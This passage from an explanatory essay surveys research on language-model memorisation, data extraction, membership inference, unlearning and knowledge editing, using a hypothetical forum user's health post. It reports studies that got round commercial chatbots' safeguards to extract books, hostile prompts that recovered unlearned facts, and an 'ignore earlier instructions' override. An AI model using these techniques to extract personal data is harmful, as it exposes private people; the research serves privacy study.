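Morris and colleagues found their own evidence for scepticism when they trained small models on carefully deduplicated web text. Once the dataset was large enough, the models reproduced training passages at almost exactly the same rate as unseen ones, so generalisation explained all the successful extractions. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that supposedly unseen text often contains near-copies of training text, and that a negative result for one procedure doesn't carry over to others. The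 two positions may be closer than they seem, because ordinary training corpora contain many repeated passages, and repetition is one reason extraction works.

### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues also measured how much information the weights can store. They trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only do better than chance by memorising. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704 bits.

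A trained model's predictions can be used to compress its training data. A sequence the model gives probability *p* needs −log₂ *p* bits, and the reduction from its original length is the amount the model has memorised. If a 704-bit sequence now needs only 100 bits, the model has memorised 604. As the dataset grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

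Other experiments give different values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on artificial facts, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 on random data with a different set-up. The models in these experiments were tiny by today's standards, with at most 20 million weights in the random-token tests by Morris and colleagues. The numbers are therefore best read as rough orders of magnitude.

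Even so, they are useful. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens. If it spread its capacity evenly over those tokens, it would have about 0.3 bits for all of Ilse's post, too little to record one yes-or-no answer. But models don't spread their capacity evenly, and at a generous 10 bits per token, this one would have room for 19 million posts like hers. A developer can therefore truthfully say that the model is much too small to contain its training data, but that doesn't show whether it contains a particular post.

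Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until they reach capacity. As the dataset grows further, they memorise less of each passage and learn more about general patterns. Feldman's theorem suggests that a model must still memorise some rare examples to be as accurate as possible.

### Whether one record was in the training data

When extraction fails, a tester can use membership inference to estimate whether a record was in the training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the record and classifies the record as training data if the loss is low. But some texts are easy to predict whether or not a model trained on them. A better test trains reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

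Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested how well an attack can tell whether a record was in a model's training data. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each attack. Their score is the chance that the attack ranks a random record from the training data above a random record from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For models that went through a normal amount of data once, the attack scored between 0.55 and 0.70, and the scores did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Repetition made the attack stronger, with a score of 0.74 on a model trained twice on half the data, against 0.62 on one trained once on all of it.

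Results for single records are less reliable than these averages. For many records, the test's accuracy was close to chance, and its result could change when the researchers varied only the random order of the training data. Even among the 1,000 highest-scoring records, only 713 had been in the training data.

Half of the candidate records in that experiment were in the training data, so a top score multiplied the odds that a record had been used by about 2.5. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer used Ilse's post. A top score would raise this to about 22%, which is a weak basis for enforcement.

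A regulator also could not train 128 copies of a large commercial model to run such a test. The test based on loss alone needs less computing but looks even less reliable. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for its success and checked it on models of up to 1.5 billion weights. The formula predicts that the test does no better than guessing once a model has trained on a hundred or more tokens per weight, as they say all contemporary language models have. This prediction is for an average record in data without duplicates. A long or unusual post, or one that many sites copied, might be easier to detect.

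Some papers report much better results. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* that most of the new methods were tested on sets of records assembled after the model was trained. The records from the training data are typically older than the others, so a test can score well by detecting the date. An auditor who compared Ilse's 2019 post with forum posts from this year could likewise mistake a difference in date for evidence that the post was in the training data. The Wikipedia controls described above were also newer than the training data, and Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on how well the controls match it. Differences in date probably matter less there, since guessing the year does not help a model recite 50 tokens exactly.

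A membership test can detect weak signs in a model's behaviour that a record was in its training data, even when the model would almost never reproduce that record. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 records that their test had correctly identified and extracted none. The easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Models in commercial use

Companies that run chatbots train them to refuse some requests and filter what comes out, so results from open models don't transfer directly. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for the rest, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 simply complied. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers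 had to get round the safeguards. For the first *Harry Potter* book, their best runs recovered the following:

| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and do not claim to have extracted as much text as possible from any of them. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. The researchers tried 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, and most runs recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly the whole text of four books, two of them still in copyright. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*.

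Lemley and Cooper report that courts have begun to consider this kind of extraction in copyright cases. For someone in Ilse's position, the more useful finding is that safeguards did not reliably stop models from reproducing memorised text. She can't learn from the study how likely a model is to reproduce her own post. The post is 150 tokens, or about 114 words, which is barely above the minimum length that Ahmed and colleagues counted. They would not have counted a reply containing only her name and the word "seizure".

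### Evidence on personal data

Much of the best evidence thus comes from books, which stand in for personal data. Books are long, researchers know which ones were in the training data, a later book by the same author makes a good control, and extracting the text doesn't violate anyone's privacy. But bestsellers are a poor guide to how well a model memorises a forum post, because people quote *Harry Potter* all over the web, while Ilse's thread may have existed in two or three copies. The results for *Sandman Slim* are probably closer to her case. Even so, one extracted sentence is enough to harm Ilse, while a reader has to extract a lot of a novel to do its author much harm.

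Several direct studies of personal data use models that the researchers first trained further on a small set of documents. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) trained models on five passes through 10,000 messages from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a bankrupt energy company. Given the text before each email address, Llama 2 7B produced 35.9% of the addresses.

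Wang and Asokan also tested diffusion language models, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Luo and colleagues had found that such models leak much less personal information than ordinary ones, but they had supplied only the text before the gap. Wang and Asokan supplied the text on both sides, as in a document with the addresses blacked out. Recovery rose by a factor of 2.5 to 4.5, and one model, LLaDA-8B, restored 40.5% of the email addresses. A court or regulator that publishes a redacted document should therefore consider whether any model has trained on the original. But the models had trained for five rounds on 10,000 emails, which is very heavy exposure, so the percentages don't apply to a post that appeared once among trillions of tokens.

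Personal data does not always follow the patterns that Carlini and colleagues found. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that how often a piece of personal information occurred in the training data poorly predicted whether it leaked. Leakage also differed markedly across seven languages, even though the models had trained on the same data. If this holds more widely, developers can't protect people just by looking for details that occur often.

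*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) examined the Pythia family, whose models have only had their original training, and concluded that language models repeat personal information and that an attacker can obtain it without a complex attack. It also reports that web training sets contain millions of pieces of such information, often undocumented. Developers who filter it out tend to rely on simple pattern matching, since using a model to check trillions of tokens would cost too much. Pattern matching can find a phone number but would be unlikely to detect that Ilse's post describes an illness.

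The results also depend on the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) separates two kinds of test. One gives the model the exact words that came before a personal detail in the training data. The other gives it something associated with the person, such as a name, and asks for the detail. The second is closer to Ilse's worry, because a stranger who looks her up will know her name but not the wording of her post. Such prompts can contain clues, though, and a model that uses them may appear to have memorised more than it has.

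### What a failed extraction leaves open

Suppose the developer sends the same prompt 300 times and Ilse's post never appears. If the true probability were 1% per attempt, there would still be a 5% chance of 300 failures in a row. The developer therefore has good grounds to rule out probabilities above about 1%, but only for that prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that longer prompts, up to 800 tokens, kept extracting passages that shorter ones had missed. The developer's filter may also have blocked the post, in which case the 300 failures are weak evidence about the weights.

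A model can memorise text that no realistic number of attempts would extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired older books with later ones by the same writers and looked for passages in the older book to which Llama 3.1 70B assigned a higher probability than to anything comparable in the newer one. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. At a thousand attempts per second, the least probable of the memorised passages could each take several times the age of the universe to extract.

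For now, strangers are unlikely to find a passage that well hidden, but better methods may change that. Cooper and colleagues note that a more systematic search can often extract, in a single run and almost word for word, passages that random sampling would produce about once in a thousand tries.

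## Experiments in removing or correcting what a model has learned

Suppose the developer accepts Ilse's objection and finds her post in the training corpus. Retraining the model would cost too much, and the methods that provably remove data don't work for a network of this size. The remaining option is to train the existing model a little further to try to undo what it learned from the post. Experiments show that this can easily stop a model from reciting a text, but that it is much harder to do so without damaging the model's other knowledge. Replacing a false claim with a true one creates other problems.

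### Raising the loss on one sentence

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses ordinary training on the forget set *F*. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to a passage *x*, the method minimises

*L*(ascent) = the average of log *p*(*x*) over *F*.

This quantity has no lowest value. However improbable a passage already is, the method can always make it less probable.

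A toy model with three weights, one each for Ilse, epilepsy and seizures, shows how gradient ascent on one fact damages others. The model gives a statement the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the sum of the weights the statement uses. "Ilse Moran has epilepsy" uses the Ilse and epilepsy weights, and "Epilepsy causes seizures" uses the epilepsy and seizures weights. All three weights start at 1. The developer applies gradient ascent only to the sentence about Ilse, and each step (with a step size of 1) lowers both of its weights by 1 − *p*.

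| Steps taken | "Ilse Moran has epilepsy" | "Epilepsy causes seizures" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 47% | 72% |
| 8 | 1% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4% |

By step 8 the model has practically forgotten the sentence about Ilse, but it has also lost most of a medical fact that nobody asked to remove. Two more steps barely affect the sentence about Ilse but cut the medical fact to 4%. The steps get longer as the model forgets the sentence, because 1 − *p* rises from 0.12 to almost 1.

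Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Negative Preference Optimization* that something similar happens in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. In language models, they observed what they call catastrophic collapse, in which forgetting improved briefly, general performance fell to zero, and the model produced gibberish. Stopping early can prevent this, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

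The damage from unlearning varies. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) recounts that one team used gradient ascent to remove Enron emails from a model with little loss of performance, while another badly damaged a model by making it unlearn toxic comments.

### Limiting the damage

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on text that the model should keep. It minimises

−*L*(*F*) + *λ*·*L*(*R*),

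where *L*(*F*) is the average loss on the forget set, *L*(*R*) the average loss on a sample of the retain set, and *λ* the importance of keeping the retained text.

In the toy model, suppose the developer puts "Epilepsy causes seizures" in the retain set and sets *λ* to 1. After ten steps, the sentence about Ilse is down to about 1%, but the medical fact is still at 67% because the seizure weight has risen to offset the lower epilepsy weight. With plain ascent, the medical fact was down to 22% when the sentence about Ilse reached 1%, at step 8. A fact outside the retain set, such as "Epilepsy is treatable", gets less protection. If it uses the epilepsy weight and another weight of 1, it falls from 88% to 37%. To protect such facts, a developer would have to guess beforehand which knowledge is at risk.

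Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, changes the forgetting term itself. It comes from a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Zhang and colleagues kept only the worse answer and put the forget set in its place. Their loss is

*L*(NPO) = (2/*β*) · the average of log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*) over *F*,

where *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the passage and *β* is a constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of the ascent method multiplied, for each passage, by

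*W* = 2*p*^*β* / (*p*^*β* + *p*₀^*β*).

At the start *p* equals *p*₀, so *W* is 1 and the two methods take the same step. If *β* is 0.1 and the probability of every token in a 50-token passage has fallen to 40% of its original value, the probability of the whole passage has fallen by a factor of about 10²⁰. *W* is then about 0.02, so the method has almost stopped lowering the passage's probability. Zhang and colleagues proved that in logistic regression the distance from the original weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They have no such proof for language models, but they saw the same stability in their experiments.

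This stability may come with weaker unlearning. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the gradients of the two methods and found that plain ascent removes the targeted data more strongly.

When Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with training on the retain set, the model answered questions about the forgotten people fluently but with the wrong facts. That is reasonable if the aim is to imitate a retrained model, which would also guess, but it causes problems for real people. If a model stops saying that Ilse has epilepsy and says she has diabetes instead, the developer has granted an objection but created a new reason for a correction request. The alternative is to train the model to answer "I don't know", but in the same experiments, models trained this way also said they didn't know common facts.

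Representation misdirection works inside the network. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called its representation, which the next layer uses. The developer picks a layer and a random direction *u*, then minimises

‖*h*(*x*) − *c*·*u*‖² + *λ*·‖*h*(*y*) − *h*₀(*y*)‖²,

where *x* is a forget passage, *y* a retain passage, *h* the representation in the model during unlearning, *h*₀ the representation in the original model, and *c* a constant. The left-hand term moves the forget text towards a meaningless point, so that the later layers have nothing useful to work with. The right-hand term keeps other text where it was. Ren and colleagues classify this as suppression, because it aims to control what the model does without removing the internal traces. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, but point to growing evidence that many such attempts also work like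 suppression.

### Two hundred invented authors

To compare these methods, researchers need to know exactly what a model learned and from where. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. In an early version, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes" or "tides" in the title, so the researchers chose the birthplaces, genres and parents' jobs themselves. They then trained existing models on all 4,000 pairs for five rounds. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, using computation proportional to the number of questions.

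One of TOFU's two scores, model utility, combines three measures of answer quality on each of three sets of questions, which cover the other invented authors, real authors and the world in general. It is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one poor result lowers it sharply. If eight results are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

Forget quality compares the model with one that never trained on the forgotten authors. For each question, the tester divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer. If the right answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, a wrong one might be that she writes romance. A statistical test checks whether these ratios follow the same distribution in both models. The score is the test's *p*-value, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as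 successful forgetting.

Maini and colleagues tried four methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, and none worked well. When they removed information about two authors, the models stayed usable, but the test still easily distinguished them from retrained models. When they removed information about more authors, the models that forgot well became unusable. One unlearned model described an author's plans as a successful series "behind running running running".

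As in the toy example, knowledge close to the target was damaged most. When gradient difference removed ten invented authors from Llama 2 7B, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated fast, answers about real authors less so, and answers about world facts hardly at all. If this holds for people on a forum, removing Ilse's post would be more likely to damage what the model learned from other members' posts than its knowledge of general facts, such as the capital of France.

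Both scores are needed because a model that produces gibberish can pass the forgetting test. It assigns similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, much like a model that never learned the facts.

Later methods did better. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model forget 20 of the 200 authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed the forgetting test and kept most of the model's utility. After they adjusted the balance between NPO and the retain term, the method could make the model forget 180 authors.

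### Leakage and repeated requests

MUSE tests forgetting on larger amounts of real text. Lee and colleagues trained one model on BBC articles published after its original training, and another on the *Harry Potter* books. The news model had to forget 0.8 million tokens of articles and keep another 1.6 million. The books model had to forget the novels but keep a fan encyclopedia about them.

The benchmark has six criteria. Three concern the people whose data the developer removes. The model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that the text was in its training data. The other three concern the developer, who wants the model to still perform well on the retained text after a single removal, larger removals and repeated ones.

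To measure leakage, MUSE runs a membership test on passages from the forget set and on similar passages that the model never saw. Let *A* be the chance that a random forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. For a retrained model *A* should be about 0.5. The leakage score is

(*A* of the unlearned model − *A* of the retrained model) / *A* of the retrained model.

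A strongly negative score means that the model still shows signs of having been trained on the text. A strongly positive one means that unlearning has made the model unusually bad at predicting the text. An investigator could then pick out Ilse's post because the model predicts it worse than any ordinary forum post, and conclude that the developer had removed it.

These are some of the results on news, with each score except leakage running from 0 to 100:

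| Model | Recites forgotten articles | Answers questions on them | Leakage | Answers questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

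Gradient ascent leaks the least of these methods, but only because it ruins the model. After NPO with a retain term, the model almost stops reciting the articles but still answers questions about them nearly as well as before. A developer who tested only for recitation would report success, even though a stranger could still learn about Ilse's health by asking the model. For both methods with a retain term, *A* is close to 1, so the membership test separates forgotten from unseen articles almost perfectly.

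Lee and colleagues then sent four removal requests in sequence, each for a different 0.8 million tokens. Performance on the retained articles tended to fall with every request. A developer could instead go back to the original model each time and remove everything requested so far, but the forget set would keep growing. Performance also fell when the researchers enlarged the forget set to 3.3 million tokens.

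### What newer methods achieve

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, tried to make forgetting stop by itself. Their loss for each token is

max(0, *τ*·log *V* − *H*),

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *τ* a chosen fraction and *H* the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Once the prediction is uncertain enough, the loss is exactly zero and the method leaves that token alone. Before every forgetting step, BLADE trains for a few steps on retained text to repair earlier damage. If the loss on retained text exceeds a limit, a penalty rises quickly and comes down only slowly.

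Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, using a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. The results here are for removing 20 authors. The combined score is higher when the model has high utility, gives the original answers a low probability and repeats little of their wording.

| Method | Utility | Probability of the forgotten answer | Overlap with its wording | Combined score |
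|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.677 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference | 0.435 | 0.047 | 0.339 | 0.617 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.590 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.572 | 0.106 | 0.322 | 0.691 |
| PDU (2025) | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.797 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.803 |

BLADE and PDU, another method that limits the damage to retained text, keep as much utility as retraining. That is real progress, since the standard methods two years earlier ruined the model on the same task. But the combined score ranks both methods above retraining, even though retraining defines success. A model that never saw the fictional authors still gets some answers partly right by guessing, which lowers its score. Representation misdirection produces the model most like the retrained one in this table, although it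 is designed only to suppress knowledge.

On the *Harry Potter* task, BLADE again scored above retraining (0.818 against 0.739). On the news task, it scored 0.544, below both PDU (0.577) and retraining (0.660). However, PDU's score fell almost to zero when the researchers made the forget set four times as large, and also after two successive removal requests. BLADE's score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 in both tests, even after four successive requests.

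The news task is hard for every method, probably because the articles to forget closely resemble the ones to keep. The two sets of news articles score 0.96 on a measure of shared vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1, while the novels and the fan encyclopedia score 0.39. A forum post among thousands of similar posts is more like the news articles than the novels.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also report that BLADE had consistently positive leakage scores on TOFU, and take this as evidence that it does not leak. By MUSE's definition, however, a large positive score is a leak too, so a positive score alone is not enough to rule out leakage. The method resisted several ways of questioning the model but was vulnerable to further training on the forgotten text.

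BLADE freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which the developer can switch off to undo a mistake. But anyone who holds the files in this form can also switch off the additional weights and undo the forgetting, since the frozen weights still encode whatever they encoded about Ilse.

The odd ranking of retrained models fits a wider criticism of unlearning benchmarks. *Position* (2024) argues that many of them share properties that can make a method look like an advance when it isn't. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research up to August 2026, also found that results depend on how a benchmark chooses its targets and retained data and how it tests for recovery. This matters more because so much work relies on the same few tests; *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models.

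### Correcting a false claim

Deleting data would not necessarily give Ilse the correction she wants, since the model might still make up a crash. She needs a method that changes the model's answer.

Knowledge editing is the method closest to that aim. It changes a particular association in the weights without retraining the model. In a well-known version called ROME, researchers first look for where the model retrieves the fact. They give it a prompt such as "Ilse Moran caused a" and add random noise to the representation of the name, so that the model no longer continues with "crash". Then they restore the original values at a single layer and token, and repeat this for each layer and token in turn. If restoring the values at one location brings back "crash", the computation at that location matters for retrieving the fact. Such locations are often in the middle layers, at the last token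 of the name.

The method treats a table of weights *W* at that place as a kind of directory. A list of numbers *k*, which represents the name, goes in, and a list *v* = *Wk*, from which later layers read facts about the person, comes out. ROME searches for a new list *v*\* that makes the model produce the desired answer, and then sets

*W*(new) = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)·*u*ᵀ.

Here *u* is a list of numbers for which *u*ᵀ*k* = 1, so the input *k* now gives exactly *v*\*. The method chooses *u* so that other names give nearly the same results as before.

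This calculation doesn't cover facts that follow from the edited one. After the edit, the model may say that Ilse never caused a crash and still advise an insurer to charge her more because of her driving record. Researchers call a model's ability to reason from an edited fact "portability" and test it separately. A developer who checks only the edited sentence and a few rewordings won't know whether the edit also changed conclusions like this one.

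The edit also needs a definite answer to insert. Benchmarks supply one, for example that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. Ilse's correction is that something didn't happen, and it isn't obvious what the model should output instead.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how well editing corrects a model's ordinary errors. They collected questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked each question again. On the usual tests, editing succeeds about 96% of the time. Under realistic conditions, six methods averaged 38.5% on a version of Llama 2. The best method, a form of further training, reached 61%, ROME reached 59%, and the worst reached about 1%.

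Most of the gap came from two features of the older tests. They fed the model the correct previous words as it answered, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid anything that came after. In one example, the edited model correctly gave the date of April Fools' Day as "April 1st", but then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, the success rate fell from 78% to 56% when answers ran until the model ended them. An edited model that said Ilse caused no crash and then described the crash would have passed the older tests.

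Rewording the question lowered the scores further for most methods. On Llama 2, ROME's success rate dropped from 59% to 41%. Strangers will ask about Ilse in words the developer didn't foresee, so the lower figure is more relevant.

The results were far worse when many corrections were made to the same model. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate across methods and models was about 9%, and ROME's was close to zero. With the further-training method, Llama 2 still answered 53% of the edited questions correctly, but it scored only 7% on unrelated ones. Another method, GRACE, left unrelated answers intact but corrected fewer than 2% of the errors. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 edits, later batches progressively undid the earlier ones. Ilse's correction could therefore work when the developer checks it but fail after the developer makes corrections for other people.

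Yang and colleagues tested only methods that change or add to a model's weights, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They say that giving the model the correct information along with each question may work better. That could be enough for rectification, since Ilse mainly cares about the answer. But it would leave the old association in the weights, and the developer would have to keep a note about the claim she disputes. Editing the weights doesn't prove deletion either. Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old fact.

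### From invented authors to a real person

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU with someone like Ilse in mind, a private person mentioned on a single web page. They are optimistic that developers can remove facts about such people without much damage to the model, because the training data contains so little about them. In their own test, removing facts about two authors did little damage, but the model still forgot them poorly.

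TOFU's statistical test is also weak for a single person. With *n* questions put to each model, the two distributions can differ at any point by up to roughly 1.36·√(2/*n*) before the *p*-value drops below 0.05. That is about 10 percentage points for 20 authors (400 questions) and 43 points for one author (20 questions). A developer could pass the test on Ilse alone even if the model still treated many of the questions about her quite differently from a retrained one.

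The models in TOFU and MUSE learned the text shortly before they had to forget it, in extra training on a small dataset. Ilse's post was in the original training run, among trillions of other tokens. *PULSE*, a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, found that existing methods often remove knowledge from such extra training but struggle with knowledge from the original run. Success with invented authors may therefore overstate how well a developer could remove what a model learned from her post. But the extra training is meant to make the model learn every fact, and a model that saw her post only once in the original run may have retained very little of it.

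Personal details have had less attention than books and biographies. In *LUME*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues note that neither TOFU nor MUSE covers personally identifiable information. Their own benchmark therefore includes one task with invented biographies that contain sensitive details and another with public biographies. These tasks are closer to what people ask developers to remove, but the benchmark still supplies a list of what to forget. In Ilse's case, someone first has to find her post, the replies and any copies.

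A real request can also be more selective than a benchmark's. TOFU tests whether a model can forget everything about an author, and Maini and colleagues left the removal of single facts about a person for later research. Ilse may want a model to forget her seizure but still know about her professional work. Unlearning does the most harm to closely related knowledge, so the facts she wants the model to keep are among those at greatest risk.

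Finally, a benchmark comes with a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, for comparison. The developer of a commercial model won't have one, because developers use these methods to avoid the cost of retraining. If the unlearned model still outputs that Ilse has epilepsy, the developer can't easily tell whether that output comes from her post or would have appeared without it. Even if the model outputs nothing about her, someone with the right technique may still be able to recover the information.

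## Tests of whether removed data can be recovered and a deletion checked

After unlearning, a model may still contain recoverable data about a person even if it reveals nothing when a developer asks about them. Whether someone can recover the data depends on their access to the model. A member of the public can only question a chatbot, but someone who has the weights can also compress the model or train it further. Experiments with these kinds of access have recovered material that standard benchmarks counted as forgotten. These results also help explain why outside auditors find deletion so hard to confirm.

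### Asking in other ways

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights on TOFU's invented authors and applied four unlearning methods to remove two of those authors. A second language model wrote hostile prompts in eight styles, such as role play, claims of authority and unfinished sentences, and rewrote the ones that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

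| Unlearning method | Forget quality on ordinary questions | Leaks under hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| Representation misdirection | 0.765 | 84.3% |

All four methods were far above the usual pass mark of 0.05 for forget quality, though that mark is lenient with only 40 questions.

As with extraction tests, the leak rates are hard to interpret without the score of a model that never trained on the two authors. In one successful attack, the prompt stressed that the question was for academic research and asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The model answered Kuwait City, which is correct but could be a guess from the name. The automatic judge also made mistakes. A person who checked ten replies agreed with it on seven, and in two of the other three the judge had counted a plausible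 but wrong answer as a leak.

Translating the questions recovered much less data. Only 33 of 1,116 translated questions produced a leak, mostly in German and Spanish. But Gupta and colleagues measured these leaks by shared wording, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

Hiding information with an instruction gives the least protection. In *DUET* (2026), experimenters put an instruction before each question telling a model not to answer questions about *Harry Potter*. Its score on those questions fell from 40.0 to 4.5, but rose to 37.6 when the user told it to ignore earlier instructions. After the experimenters trained the same behaviour into the weights, the same request raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3. Changing the weights can therefore stop some attacks that defeat an instruction.

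A model that doesn't reveal removed data when asked directly may still reveal it when given hints. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested models that had been made to forget the faces of three celebrities. In some tests they added related background to the question without naming the person, and in others they trained the models further. They conclude that many methods hide knowledge without fully removing it. Someone who already knows Ilse's town and employer could try giving those details to a text model as hints.

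### Compressing the model

People who run a downloaded model on their own computer often save memory by storing its weights at lower precision, which is called quantisation. At four bits per weight, each group of weights has only 16 possible values, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest one.

Rounding a model's weights to compress it can undo the small changes made by unlearning. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.520 to 0.521. Both round to 0.5. If the weights are spread evenly between the available values and unlearning shifts each by 0.001, about 99% will round to the same value as before. The compressed model could then be very close to a compressed copy of the original. Unlearning methods that take small steps to protect other knowledge would be the most affected.

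Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, mention as a separate risk that quantisation can revive removed knowledge, but they do not test their own method against it. A developer who publishes weights should repeat the forgetting tests on quantised copies, which takes little effort.

### Training the model further

In the strongest tests, the tester trains the unlearned model a little more and checks what removed information returns. If the tester trains it on Ilse's own post, the result proves little, since the model may have learned the post again. Deeb and Roger designed a test in 2024 that avoids this problem, and Xiao and colleagues also use it. The tester splits the forget set into two parts that reveal as little as possible about each other. The developer makes the model unlearn both parts, then the tester trains it on one and asks it about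 the other.

Suppose a developer tries to remove the posts of 100 forum members, including Ilse, from a model. Someone who has 80 of the other removed posts trains the model on them and then asks it about Ilse. Those 80 posts contain nothing about her, so if the model mentions her seizure, the information was still in its weights. Xiao and colleagues report that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods.

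Further training can restore removed data even when the new material is unrelated to it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments in which a model regained business knowledge after training on chemistry, and reproduced a removed passage of *Harry Potter* after training on general descriptions of the characters. A company that adapts a model for customer support could therefore restore removed data by accident.

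### Why the knowledge comes back

Yoon and colleagues argue that the form of the sentences in new training data matters more than their topic for recovering removed knowledge. Researchers used to think that topic mattered most. Yoon and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark had trained models for longer on the more relevant texts. When they gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best result, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much *Harry Potter* knowledge as text about Harry Potter did.

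In their main experiment, they made a version of Llama 2 forget ten of TOFU's authors, then tested whether it could still give an author's full name from the place and date of birth. One training set contained other questions about the same ten authors, and often included their full names. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded like the test questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the other facts about the ten authors recovered none of the removed names, while training on the questions about different authors recovered some after only a few updates.

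Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating an answer into its template ("The full name of the author is") and its keyword (the name). The template recurs across the forget set, so unlearning suppresses it more strongly than the names. Further training on similar sentences restores the template, and the model can then produce the name again. If this is right, a model that has unlearned "My name is Ilse Moran and I had a seizure at work" might produce it again after training on other people's posts that begin "My name is". A company that lets customers train its models could block data that mentions Ilse, but it could hardly block all text that begins with such a common phrase.

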